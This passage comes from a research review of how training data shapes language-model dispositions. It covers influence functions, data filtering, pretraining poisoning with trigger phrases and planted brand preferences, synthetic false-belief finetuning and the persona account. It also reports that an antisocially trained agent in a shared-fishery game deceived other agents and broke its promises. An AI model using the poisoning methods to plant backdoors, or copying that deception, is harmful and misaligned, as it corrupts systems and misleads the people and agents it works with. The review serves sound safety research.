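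| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

These figures are for the best method in each row, using models trained on about 5 billion tokens. GradSim was the weakest throughout, and K-FAC came close to TrackStar on facts. EK-FAC's extra pass made almost no difference, raising the average from 55.9% to 56.1% in a separate comparison on the grammar tests.

The other sentences in the top ten were not all mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model match "boy" with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France makes "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions.

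Facts were also hard to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, and many that named only the rarer half. On facts that Wikipedia covered well, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 of 3,221 facts changed from right to wrong. For many of the others, the rest of the corpus apparently held enough indirect evidence or made the right answer easy enough to guess.

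The models were small and the researchers trained each only once, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. Still, this is the best available check on pretraining. High-scoring text is usually relevant, but it is often not the text a person would name as the source.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, ran a different test of methods that follow a model through each training step. They skipped one example at one step, continued training, and compared the actual change with the predicted one. For GPT-2, an early language model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.37. It rose to 0.73 when the formula accounted for AdamW, the procedure that nearly all developers use to update parameters. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the improved method's correlation was between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the size of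 the training steps. The error grew with the amount of training that followed the example. This is a problem for tracing web pages, because trillions of tokens may follow an essay that appears early in pretraining.

Which documents rank as most influential also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven finetuned models. Methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words mostly ranked the training data differently, and how closely the rankings matched depended on the task. Saying that one document was more influential than another therefore means little without saying which method was used.

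### Why a disposition is harder to trace than a fact

A disposition is harder to trace to a single document than a fact, which one sentence can state and which comes with names to search for. Trust in people, for example, shows up in thousands of answers with few words in common, and a text can encourage it without mentioning trust. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter could isolate and that probably depended on specific examples, and most dispositions meet neither condition. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, the researchers also needed the ungrammatical sentence in each pair to get good results. Similar pairs would be harder to make for a disposition, because a trusting answer and a suspicious one usually differ in much more than one word.

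The usual score is also biased towards surface features. The loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient reflects everything that makes those tokens likely, including topic, names and layout as well as attitude. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give an example from a model finetuned on extreme opinions. Asked about revenge, it recommended a weapon and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, which have more to do with the added remarks than with the violence.

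Their remedy is to change what the formula explains. They start with a direction v in the model's internal activity that tracks a trait, such as being "evil" or flattering the user. If a(q) is the model's activity at one layer when it processes the query, then v · a(q) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts the gradient of that number where the gradient of the query's loss used to be:

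score(z) = ∇[v · a(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

For the revenge query, the leading training text was now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by finetuning models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, removing the examples with the highest scores, and training again. Across four such datasets, filtering with Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. A simple version that measures v · a for each document, without computing gradients, was 20 times as fast and often about as good. It sometimes failed when the harmful examples looked nothing like the test questions, as with faulty solutions to maths problems.

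They also used real conversations that people had written for an open-source assistant. Finetuning on all of them raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Finetuning on only the 5% that the fast version ranked as safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. So attribution can work for a disposition in human writing, although the disposition moved by less than two points and the writing was finetuning data made for an assistant.

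### When removing the right documents changes nothing

Other attempts to remove a disposition by filtering out training documents have been less successful. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee finetuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Targeted removal did no better than random removal for almost every behaviour. Only about 0.2% of the examples called somebody's feelings or concerns valid, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say this any less often.

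The exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common when they removed the examples that taught it. The methods also worked in a control experiment, where half of the examples were reckless financial advice that caused wider misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was 18.7% with all the data, 13.9% after removing a random half and 12.2% after removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest. It fell to 2.7% when they used a simple classifier of the model's internal activity to choose what to remove, and to zero when another language model read the examples and chose. EK-FAC, the gradient-based method that needed the most computation, was therefore the least useful of those they tried.

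Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviours were already in the model as part of an assistant character, and that almost any finetuning brings that character out. Training on coding problems alone still produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. If they are right, those habits come from earlier training text, which this experiment did not change. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from the model as it was before midtraining, but still not well. The study used a low-compute form of finetuning on 1% of the usual data, and some of its results may not replicate. Removing bold type from the training text had no effect on the model's use of bold, but it reduced it in a quick replication by a commenter on Rosser and Lee's post.

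A pretraining experiment had a similar problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Common function words and isolated odd tokens had inflated the scores of harmless documents. Targeting units smaller than a document worked better. When the team identified toxic stretches of a few tokens and suppressed them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

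Deleting documents may be a poor way to test whether a method has picked out useful ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to choose 2.5% of the finetuning data, then deleted it, counted it twice, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They mainly wanted to change how willing a model was to say that a question has no reliable answer. In four models, deleting or double-counting the data had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting the answers could both increase and decrease this willingness.

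They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The figures below are OLMo2-7B's safety scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests. The model scored 0.841 with unchanged data.

| Change to the chosen examples | Examples with scores predicting more refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
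| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice made the model less safe, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them to discourage refusal halved the score, a much larger drop than rewriting random examples the same way caused. Rewriting to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

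Deleting documents is the closer comparison for someone who writes on the web, because it is equivalent to never having published them. The weak effects of deletion suggest that a model can usually learn the same lesson from other documents. Rewriting adds a lesson that the rest of the data may not contain, and here the rewriting put uniform answers into a fortieth of a small, influential dataset. This result shows that text in the right place can change a disposition a great deal, but it doesn't show that scattered essays do.

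### Negligible alone, large together

A simple average shows how many undetectable effects can add up to a large one. Suppose that a model's trust in people were simply the average stance of a million documents, where +1 is trusting, 0 is neutral and −1 is distrustful:

trust = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n, with n = 1,000,000.

If one author publishes a trusting page in place of a neutral one, the average rises by 0.000001, so 100,000 authors doing the same would raise it by 0.1.

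Suppose that chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. The joint effect is ten times as large, so a single pair of runs would almost certainly reveal it. The effect of one page is 10,000 times smaller than the noise, so researchers would need about 800 million runs with the page and another 800 million without it just to get the standard error down to half of the effect. Influence functions avoid the noise by working from a single trained model, but this also means they can't show that the effect would appear in a second run.

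The 1/n in the influence formula plays the same role as the division by a million. If effects added up, the effect of removing a group of documents would be the sum of their scores, and a thousand tiny scores of the same sign would matter. Scores of opposite sign would cancel. A corpus with 100,000 trusting pages and 100,000 equally distrustful ones has the same average as a neutral one.

Real models don't follow this sum exactly, and Matlin and colleagues warn against treating summed document scores as the effect of a group. Suppose a thousand pages make the same point and a model needs only a hundred of them to learn it. Removing any one page changes nothing, so the leave-one-out effects are all zero and sum to zero, even though removing all thousand would keep the model from learning the point. Adding another thousand pages on the same point would change nothing. Document scores would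 be zero in both cases, but training with and without the whole body of writing can show the difference.

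## How much added text it takes to change a preference or belief

Researchers who add text to a corpus to test its effect on a model report the amount either as a number of documents or as a share of the corpus's tokens. If a few hundred documents can shift a model whatever else is in its training data, a small group of writers could affect even the largest models, but if the added text has to reach a certain share, the group must grow along with the corpus.

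### A behaviour learned from 250 documents

The best-known evidence that it takes a fixed number of documents to change a model's behaviour, whatever the model's size, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents in which a rare phrase, called a trigger, was followed by gibberish. They then tested whether the finished models wrote gibberish after the trigger. The models didn't learn the behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250.

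The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text, yet the trigger worked about equally well in both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia-6.9B on data in which between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were planted, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In finetuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Model size can't explain the finetuning result, because the model stayed the same. It might have offset the dilution in the pretraining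 runs, since larger models learn more from each example.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to values. No other document contains the trigger phrase, so ordinary text doesn't train the model to continue it differently. A contested question has a large body of text on each side, and training on each document pulls the model towards that document's view. The researchers also warn that they studied only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more data.

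### If a model followed the balance of opinion

A simple model shows how much difference competing text can make. Suppose that N documents in a corpus take a side on some question, that a fraction b of them are favourable, and that the trained model gives the favourable answer with probability b. Adding k favourable documents changes the balance to

b′ = (bN + k) ÷ (N + k),

which is a rise of (1 − b) × k ÷ (N + k).

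If 60% of a million documents are favourable, adding ten thousand favourable ones makes 610,000 out of 1,010,000, or about 60.4%. If only fifty documents take a side and thirty of them are favourable, adding fifty favourable ones makes 80 out of 100, or 80%. Reaching 70% would take about 333,000 added favourable documents in the first case and 17 in the second.

N counts only documents about the question, so the effect of a growing corpus depends on what the developer adds. If the developer doubles the corpus with more web pages of the same kind, N and the number of documents writers need for the same shift both roughly double. In that case, token share is the better measure of the dose. If the developer adds only code and mathematics, neither number changes.

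A trigger is the extreme case, where N is zero. A single document then brings the balance to 100%, however large the corpus is. This explains why the amount of ordinary text made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The simple model leaves out the minimum number of exposures needed to learn a behaviour, so it doesn't explain why 100 documents failed.

A change in the balance can also look larger or smaller depending on how the model's answers are chosen. With random sampling, a model that gives the favourable answer a 60% probability will produce it about six times out of ten. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model will produce it every time. The answer then stays the same when the probability rises from 60% to 80%, but reverses when it rises from 49% to 51%. Tests that only record which of two answers is more likely have the same problem.

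### Preferences between companies

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported the first pretraining experiment on planted preferences in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens and covered 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons. It favoured a randomly chosen product in each pair and the wrong answer in each factual comparison, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

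After both supervised finetuning and preference tuning, these models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on questions that the planted text hadn't used. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. If the researchers divided the planted text evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total, far less than the 0.1% planted overall. However, the planted text consisted of short conversations in which an assistant answered the same kind of question used in the test. Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for a gibberish trigger, which still worked at 0.001%.

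Graf and colleagues built on this design with lower doses. They trained separate models for each of three company pairs (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts that favoured one company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They added 40 of these to the training data and kept 20 for testing. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest.

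The table shows the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs. SFT is supervised finetuning, which used no planted text.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
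| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the largest base model shifted almost four times as far as the smallest, but at the highest dose all five sizes scored between 71.5% and 73.9%. In the largest model, raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points. Adding more copies of the same 40 texts had apparently stopped making a difference, although the model was still far from favouring the chosen company every time.

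Finetuning removed most of the shift, especially in the two largest models. The 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points left at 1.3 billion parameters are hard to interpret, because each score comes from only 60 test prompts and varying the dose a hundredfold made almost no difference. All 15 differences after finetuning are positive, which suggests a small real effect. But the three in each row are measured against the same clean model, so an unusually low score for that model would raise all three.

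The planted texts in the table had labels marking a user's question and an assistant's answer. Graf and colleagues also tested the texts without these labels, the closest the experiment came to ordinary prose. When the unlabeled texts made up 0.1% of tokens, the base models shifted by 17.4 to 19.6 points, about as much as with labels. After finetuning, the shift was 9.0 points in the smallest model and −0.3 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters and showed no sign of the planted preference. Even without labels, each text was still a question followed by a short answer saying which company was better. An essay that mentions Citroen while discussing something else could have a much weaker effect, but nobody tested one.

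### Token count or token share

The planted texts must also have been repeated many times. The printed examples are roughly 50 tokens long, so 40 texts of that length contain only about 2,000 tokens. For them to make up 0.001% of the largest model's training data, each text would have to appear about 260 times, and for 0.1%, about 26,000 times. Deduplication would remove nearly all of these copies from a real corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how many different texts by different people would have the same effect.

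Base models that received similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the tokens' shares of the training data differed tenfold. The 65-million-parameter model received about 260,000 planted tokens at a share of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model received about 284,000 at a share of 0.001% and shifted by 11.1 points. With about ten times as many planted tokens, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively.

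This result resembles the fixed number of documents that Souly and colleagues found, but here too model size and corpus size rose together, and no finetuning experiment separated their effects. A larger model may have learned enough from each text to offset the dilution. Little other text may have competed with the added texts, because few web pages compare Citroen with Renault. Under either explanation, the result might not hold for immigration or for trust in AI.

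The two readings give very different numbers for a large corpus. The lowest dose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, or 400 essays of 1,000 words. If the effect depends on token share, the same share of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text would be 59 million tokens, or about 45,000 essays. Both figures assume that the essays only state the preference and that they all pass the filters, which remove most of what people publish. Tice and colleagues used a much larger dose, about 1% of training tokens, to change how models act as AI systems.

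There is also a theoretical argument for share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a model trained on a mixture in which a small fraction ε of the text comes from an added source. If the loss is smooth and the model has reached its minimum, the parameters move by

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g,

where H is the Hessian that also appears in influence functions, and g is the gradient on the added text minus the gradient on the rest. The movement is proportional to the share. The loss on other text rises only with ε², because the model starts at the bottom of a valley. A tenth of the dose would then move a disposition a tenth as far and do a hundredth of the damage to general performance. A developer who watched only the overall loss could easily miss the change.

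Real training doesn't follow this rule. When Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the pretraining text, the damage grew as a fractional power of the corrupted share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. The shift in company preferences wasn't proportional to the dose either. In the smallest base model, the first tenfold increase in dose roughly tripled the shift and the second doubled it.

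### How often a fact must appear

Experiments with invented facts give a better idea of how many exposures learning takes, because those facts can't appear elsewhere in the corpus. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports one such experiment on models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, steeply up to about 300, and levelled off near 1,000. On a curve like this, going from 10 exposures to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

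Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed the process step by step. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued pretraining while inserting passages about imaginary people and places. After each insertion, the model gave the new facts a higher probability for a short time and then began to forget them. The fraction still retained t steps after the last peak is

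R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first insertion) ÷ (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first insertion).

R is the share of the gain that remains, from 1 at the peak to 0 when all of it is gone. The gain faded along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. A fact stays learned only if it appears again in training before too much of the gain is lost. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each insertion than the 1-billion-parameter one, but having already trained on more text did not increase a model's gain.

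A fixed number of documents isn't always enough, partly because spreading the same number of copies over a longer training run leaves more time for forgetting between them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating them up to 256 times. Models of the same size memorised the inserted text less well in the larger corpus. Dilution may have mattered here and not for Souly and colleagues because reciting a passage requires many exact details, while producing gibberish after a trigger requires one crude rule. A disposition is probably simpler than a passage, but far more text competes with it than with a trigger.

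Sometimes a model doesn't learn a fact even after thousands of exposures. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the details at 40%. They argue that a small model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever lowers the total loss most. When the biographies' share of the tokens is below some threshold, that is general web text. The threshold falls as models grow.

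These thresholds don't apply directly to opinions. The smaller model's dataset covered 320,000 people with five random details each, or 1.6 million details to memorise. A lean towards one company takes up almost no capacity by comparison, and the company experiment found shifts at shares thousands of times smaller. But the result shows that many exposures don't guarantee a model will learn something when other text is more useful for lowering the loss.

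Varying the text also changes what a model learns from a given number of exposures. Chang and colleagues inserted some passages as ten identical copies and others in ten different wordings. Identical copies raised the probabilities more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps both methods had reached about the same level. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeated and varied text in further training of finished models. Varied examples made the knowledge easier to apply. Models trained on one repeated statement often gave roughly correct answers to new kinds of question, but they scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking.

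That gives some support to the idea that many people's writing could have a combined effect, because independent writers who share a view naturally word it differently. The planted copies in the company experiment may have been an inefficient way to teach a preference.

Evidence from natural text is less exact because nobody controls how often each fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether a model could recall it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone didn't determine what a model learned or forgot, and that the timing of a fact and the form of the names in it might also matter.

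### Opposing claims and source cues

The balance-of-opinion model also assumes that every document counts equally. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, a single false rule produced all the wrong answers of a given type. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct one 49.3% of the probability after a correction for length. This matched the balance in the training data almost exactly, so the model did not favor correct solutions. Models of up to 3 billion parameters did the same in a later test.

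When the wrong answers came from random errors instead, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability. With four different random errors for every correct solution, it received 36.1%, even though it made up only 20% of the answers. Consistent answers therefore kept at least their share of the probability, while scattered errors received less than theirs. Opinions could work similarly if one side of a debate agrees on its reasons and the other raises many incompatible objections. But opinions often don't follow rules that a model can learn, as mathematical answers do, so the result may not carry over.

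Krestnikov also varied the ratio of correct solutions to solutions that followed the consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models ranked its answer higher in 72% of pairs. At 80%, that rose to 90% of pairs. These percentages count only how often the false answer ranked higher, so they can exaggerate a modest difference in probability.

The style of a text also affects how much it influences a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting claims. The models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and favoured its claims over those in more careless text. This preference was clearer in larger models. It seems to come from the rest of the corpus, because models gave more weight to features that usually accompanied claims supported by most of the data. The researchers could create or erase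 preferences by changing that association. Two essays expressing the same opinion may therefore affect a model differently, even if each appears in the corpus once.

In finetuning, adding clean examples can strengthen a planted trait instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) mixed examples of a planted persona with clean examples of the same kind. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the two models tested showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, they showed it 71.9% and 77.3% of the time. In a related test, using general instructions as the clean data almost entirely prevented the persona from appearing. Nobody has found the same reversal for an opinion in pretraining.

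### Order and learning rate

Later training text can weaken what a model learned earlier, an effect the balance model leaves out because it treats a document the same whenever it appears. Wei and colleagues inserted passages at different stages of pretraining and found that models could forget passages that appeared only early on. The German-switching trigger also weakened when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, but it still partly worked after more than a thousand further steps.

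The amount of other text a model has already trained on seems to matter less. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia-6.9B from about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through pretraining, and trained each on the same planted text at the same learning rate. All three learned the trigger after about four batches.

The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each training step. During finetuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 examples to switch languages reliably, and 90 when the learning rate was lowered by a factor of 16. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the advantage of appearing late. When Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B with a falling rate, examples at the end had much less effect than under a constant rate.

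Developers normally shuffle pretraining documents, so any one essay's position in the training run is largely random. A large body of writing is spread across the whole run, so differences in timing partly average out, and later essays can reinforce what the model learned from earlier ones.

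## How descriptions turn into behaviour

In the brand and company experiments, the planted texts answered the same kind of question that the researchers later asked. Public writing rarely does this. It describes people, events and machines, so it can shift a disposition only if a model turns those descriptions into behaviour. Several experiments show that models can do this, though the reason is less settled. The clearest demonstrations used text far more uniform than anything on the web.

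### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and trained language models on sentences about them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. In the test, a model had to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary English question that didn't mention German. To pass, it had to use information from its training data that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

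Repeating the same sentence did not work. After training on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% without the training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Training on 300 different wordings instead raised accuracy to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot did, but acting on the description was harder, and larger models were better at it. Combining two documents was harder still. The best model scored 9% when some documents said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, others said what Pangolin did, and the test named only Latent.

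Later training can turn a weak tendency like this into a strong one. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to one point for a positive review and ten points for writing in German. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A model trained without those descriptions never learned to earn the bonus. A description can therefore affect which behaviour reinforcement learning finds and strengthens, although the researchers designed the reward in this experiment to match the description.

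*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger effects from synthetic document finetuning, further training of a finished model on generated articles, posts and papers that assert or assume a chosen claim. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed with the same number of web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model's answers mostly fitted the false claims, even when it was told that it had just been trained on something false.

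Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing it.

### The persona account

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic offer an explanation of why models act on descriptions. To predict text by many writers, a model has to learn the behaviour of many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. The paper calls these learned characters personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Statements about the Assistant and examples of its speech are both evidence about its character, so training on either can change how the model behaves as the Assistant.

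In its strictest form, the account treats further training as an update of probabilities. If a training example shows the response y to the prompt x, then for each possible character c,

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c).

Suppose the model gives 99% of the weight to a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and 1% to a malicious programmer, who leaves one in half of them. One insecure program raises the malicious programmer's weight to about a third. If models work this way, web writing matters because it supplies the characters and their starting weights. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version of the account somewhat too strong for the evidence.

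The account explains some odd results. Training a model to write insecure code can make it say that it wants to harm people, but the effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since a helpful programmer would also write it on request. Another example suggests that a model took a goal directly from fiction. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal.

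There is also evidence from inside models. If the account is right, a base model should already contain what *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) calls the "ingredients" of the assistant's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, early in pretraining, models form directions in their internal activity that track character traits. Pushing the finished model's activity along these early directions still changed how strongly it showed the traits.

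In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added a character to the pretraining text by inserting short first-person comments into about 10% of documents. Each comment reacted to the text before it in line with a written set of values. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas unlike its training text. Models trained on the comments only at the end of pretraining, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits of the comments shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character.

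This is good evidence that a voice in the pretraining text can supply an assistant's values. But a special marker came before each comment in that voice and later introduced the assistant's answers, an advantage no web author has. A blogger's voice would be one among millions, and post-training might never draw on it.

Some evidence fits the account less well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user posed a probability problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with the coin result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote in the user's voice, and selecting a character for the assistant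 would not obviously do that.

Reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that no character in the pretraining text showed. Marks and colleagues expect more chances for this to happen as developers expand post-training, though they did not find that the persona selection account became less useful during 2025. A comment on the forum version of *the persona selection model* suggests that large amounts of reinforcement learning may distort the selected persona instead of switching to a different one. In either case, the characters in web text would explain less of what a finished assistant does.

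### Four descriptions of the people who use AI

Most public writing is neither about AI assistants nor in their voice. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether descriptions of people could change how a model treats them. They started with 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a brand strategist analysing competitors, and had a language model write about them in forum threads, news articles, research papers and other formats. Each document had four versions, with the same task, setting and format but a different main motive for using AI:

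- Prosocial users want to benefit other people.
- Self-advancing users pursue their own goals legitimately.
- Task-focused users just want to finish the job.
- Antisocial users want to exploit or deceive others.

In one prosocial thread, the strategist helps a struggling artisans' cooperative. In the antisocial version, the strategist looks for psychological weaknesses in a competitor's clients.

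Each set had 12,358 documents, averaging almost 900 words. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished open model from Alibaba, on each set for about three passes, and repeated every run with three random seeds. On multiple-choice questions about why people use AI, endorsement of the antisocial picture rose from 6.7% in the original model to 97.8% in the models trained on the antisocial set. These models also rated the world in general as less good and less safe.

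In the trust game, a model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. The table shows the average amount the model sent, in dollars, after seeing a record of ten past exchanges.

| Other player and record | Original model | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who returned plenty | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
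| AI user who returned plenty | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device that returned plenty | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person who returned little | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device that returned little | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

After antisocial training, the models sent almost nothing to an exploitative person but most of their money to a device with the same record, so their distrust was directed at people. When people had good records, the models mainly distrusted AI users, the group that appeared in the documents.

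Other results are harder to interpret. With no record of past exchanges, the antisocial models sent strangers $3.47 on average, compared with the original model's $1.54. They were therefore less trusting than the prosocial models, but no less trusting than the original model. The prosocial models sent nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten. The amount a model sent was also not always consistent with the return it predicted. The training seems to have changed how the models played the game in ways unrelated to trust.

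The clearest effect was on how models interpreted requests. Kumar and colleagues used tasks written in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. After antisocial training, models attributed bad intent to 78% of the harmless requests, while every other model did so for at most 2%. For ambiguous requests, the figures were 99% and at most 23%. Seeing a user's earlier requests changed how the other models judged ambiguous requests, but not how the antisocial models did. A real assistant with this disposition would suspect honest users even after seeing their earlier requests.

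Yet the antisocial models were more willing to help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 on a scale from refusal to full assistance, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Greater suspicion alone would have made them more cautious.

### The shared fishery

The researchers also tested cooperation in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Groups of five original models kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs.

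Replacing one agent with an antisocial model ended the fishery early in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average. The replacement took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. It privately planned to mislead the group in every run, and it broke its word in 82% of the months that followed a promise about its catch. In one run it chose a catch just over the agreed limit because it could call the excess a mistake, and it later called it one. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

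Groups of only prosocial models lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original models, so the training had also damaged their play. All the models had needed extra training to answer in the right format, and some problems remained. In one all-antisocial group, two agents stopped discussing fish and repeated a passage about a user's hidden motives that could have come from the training documents. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore be imitation of recent training text.

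### Beliefs about people or a change of character

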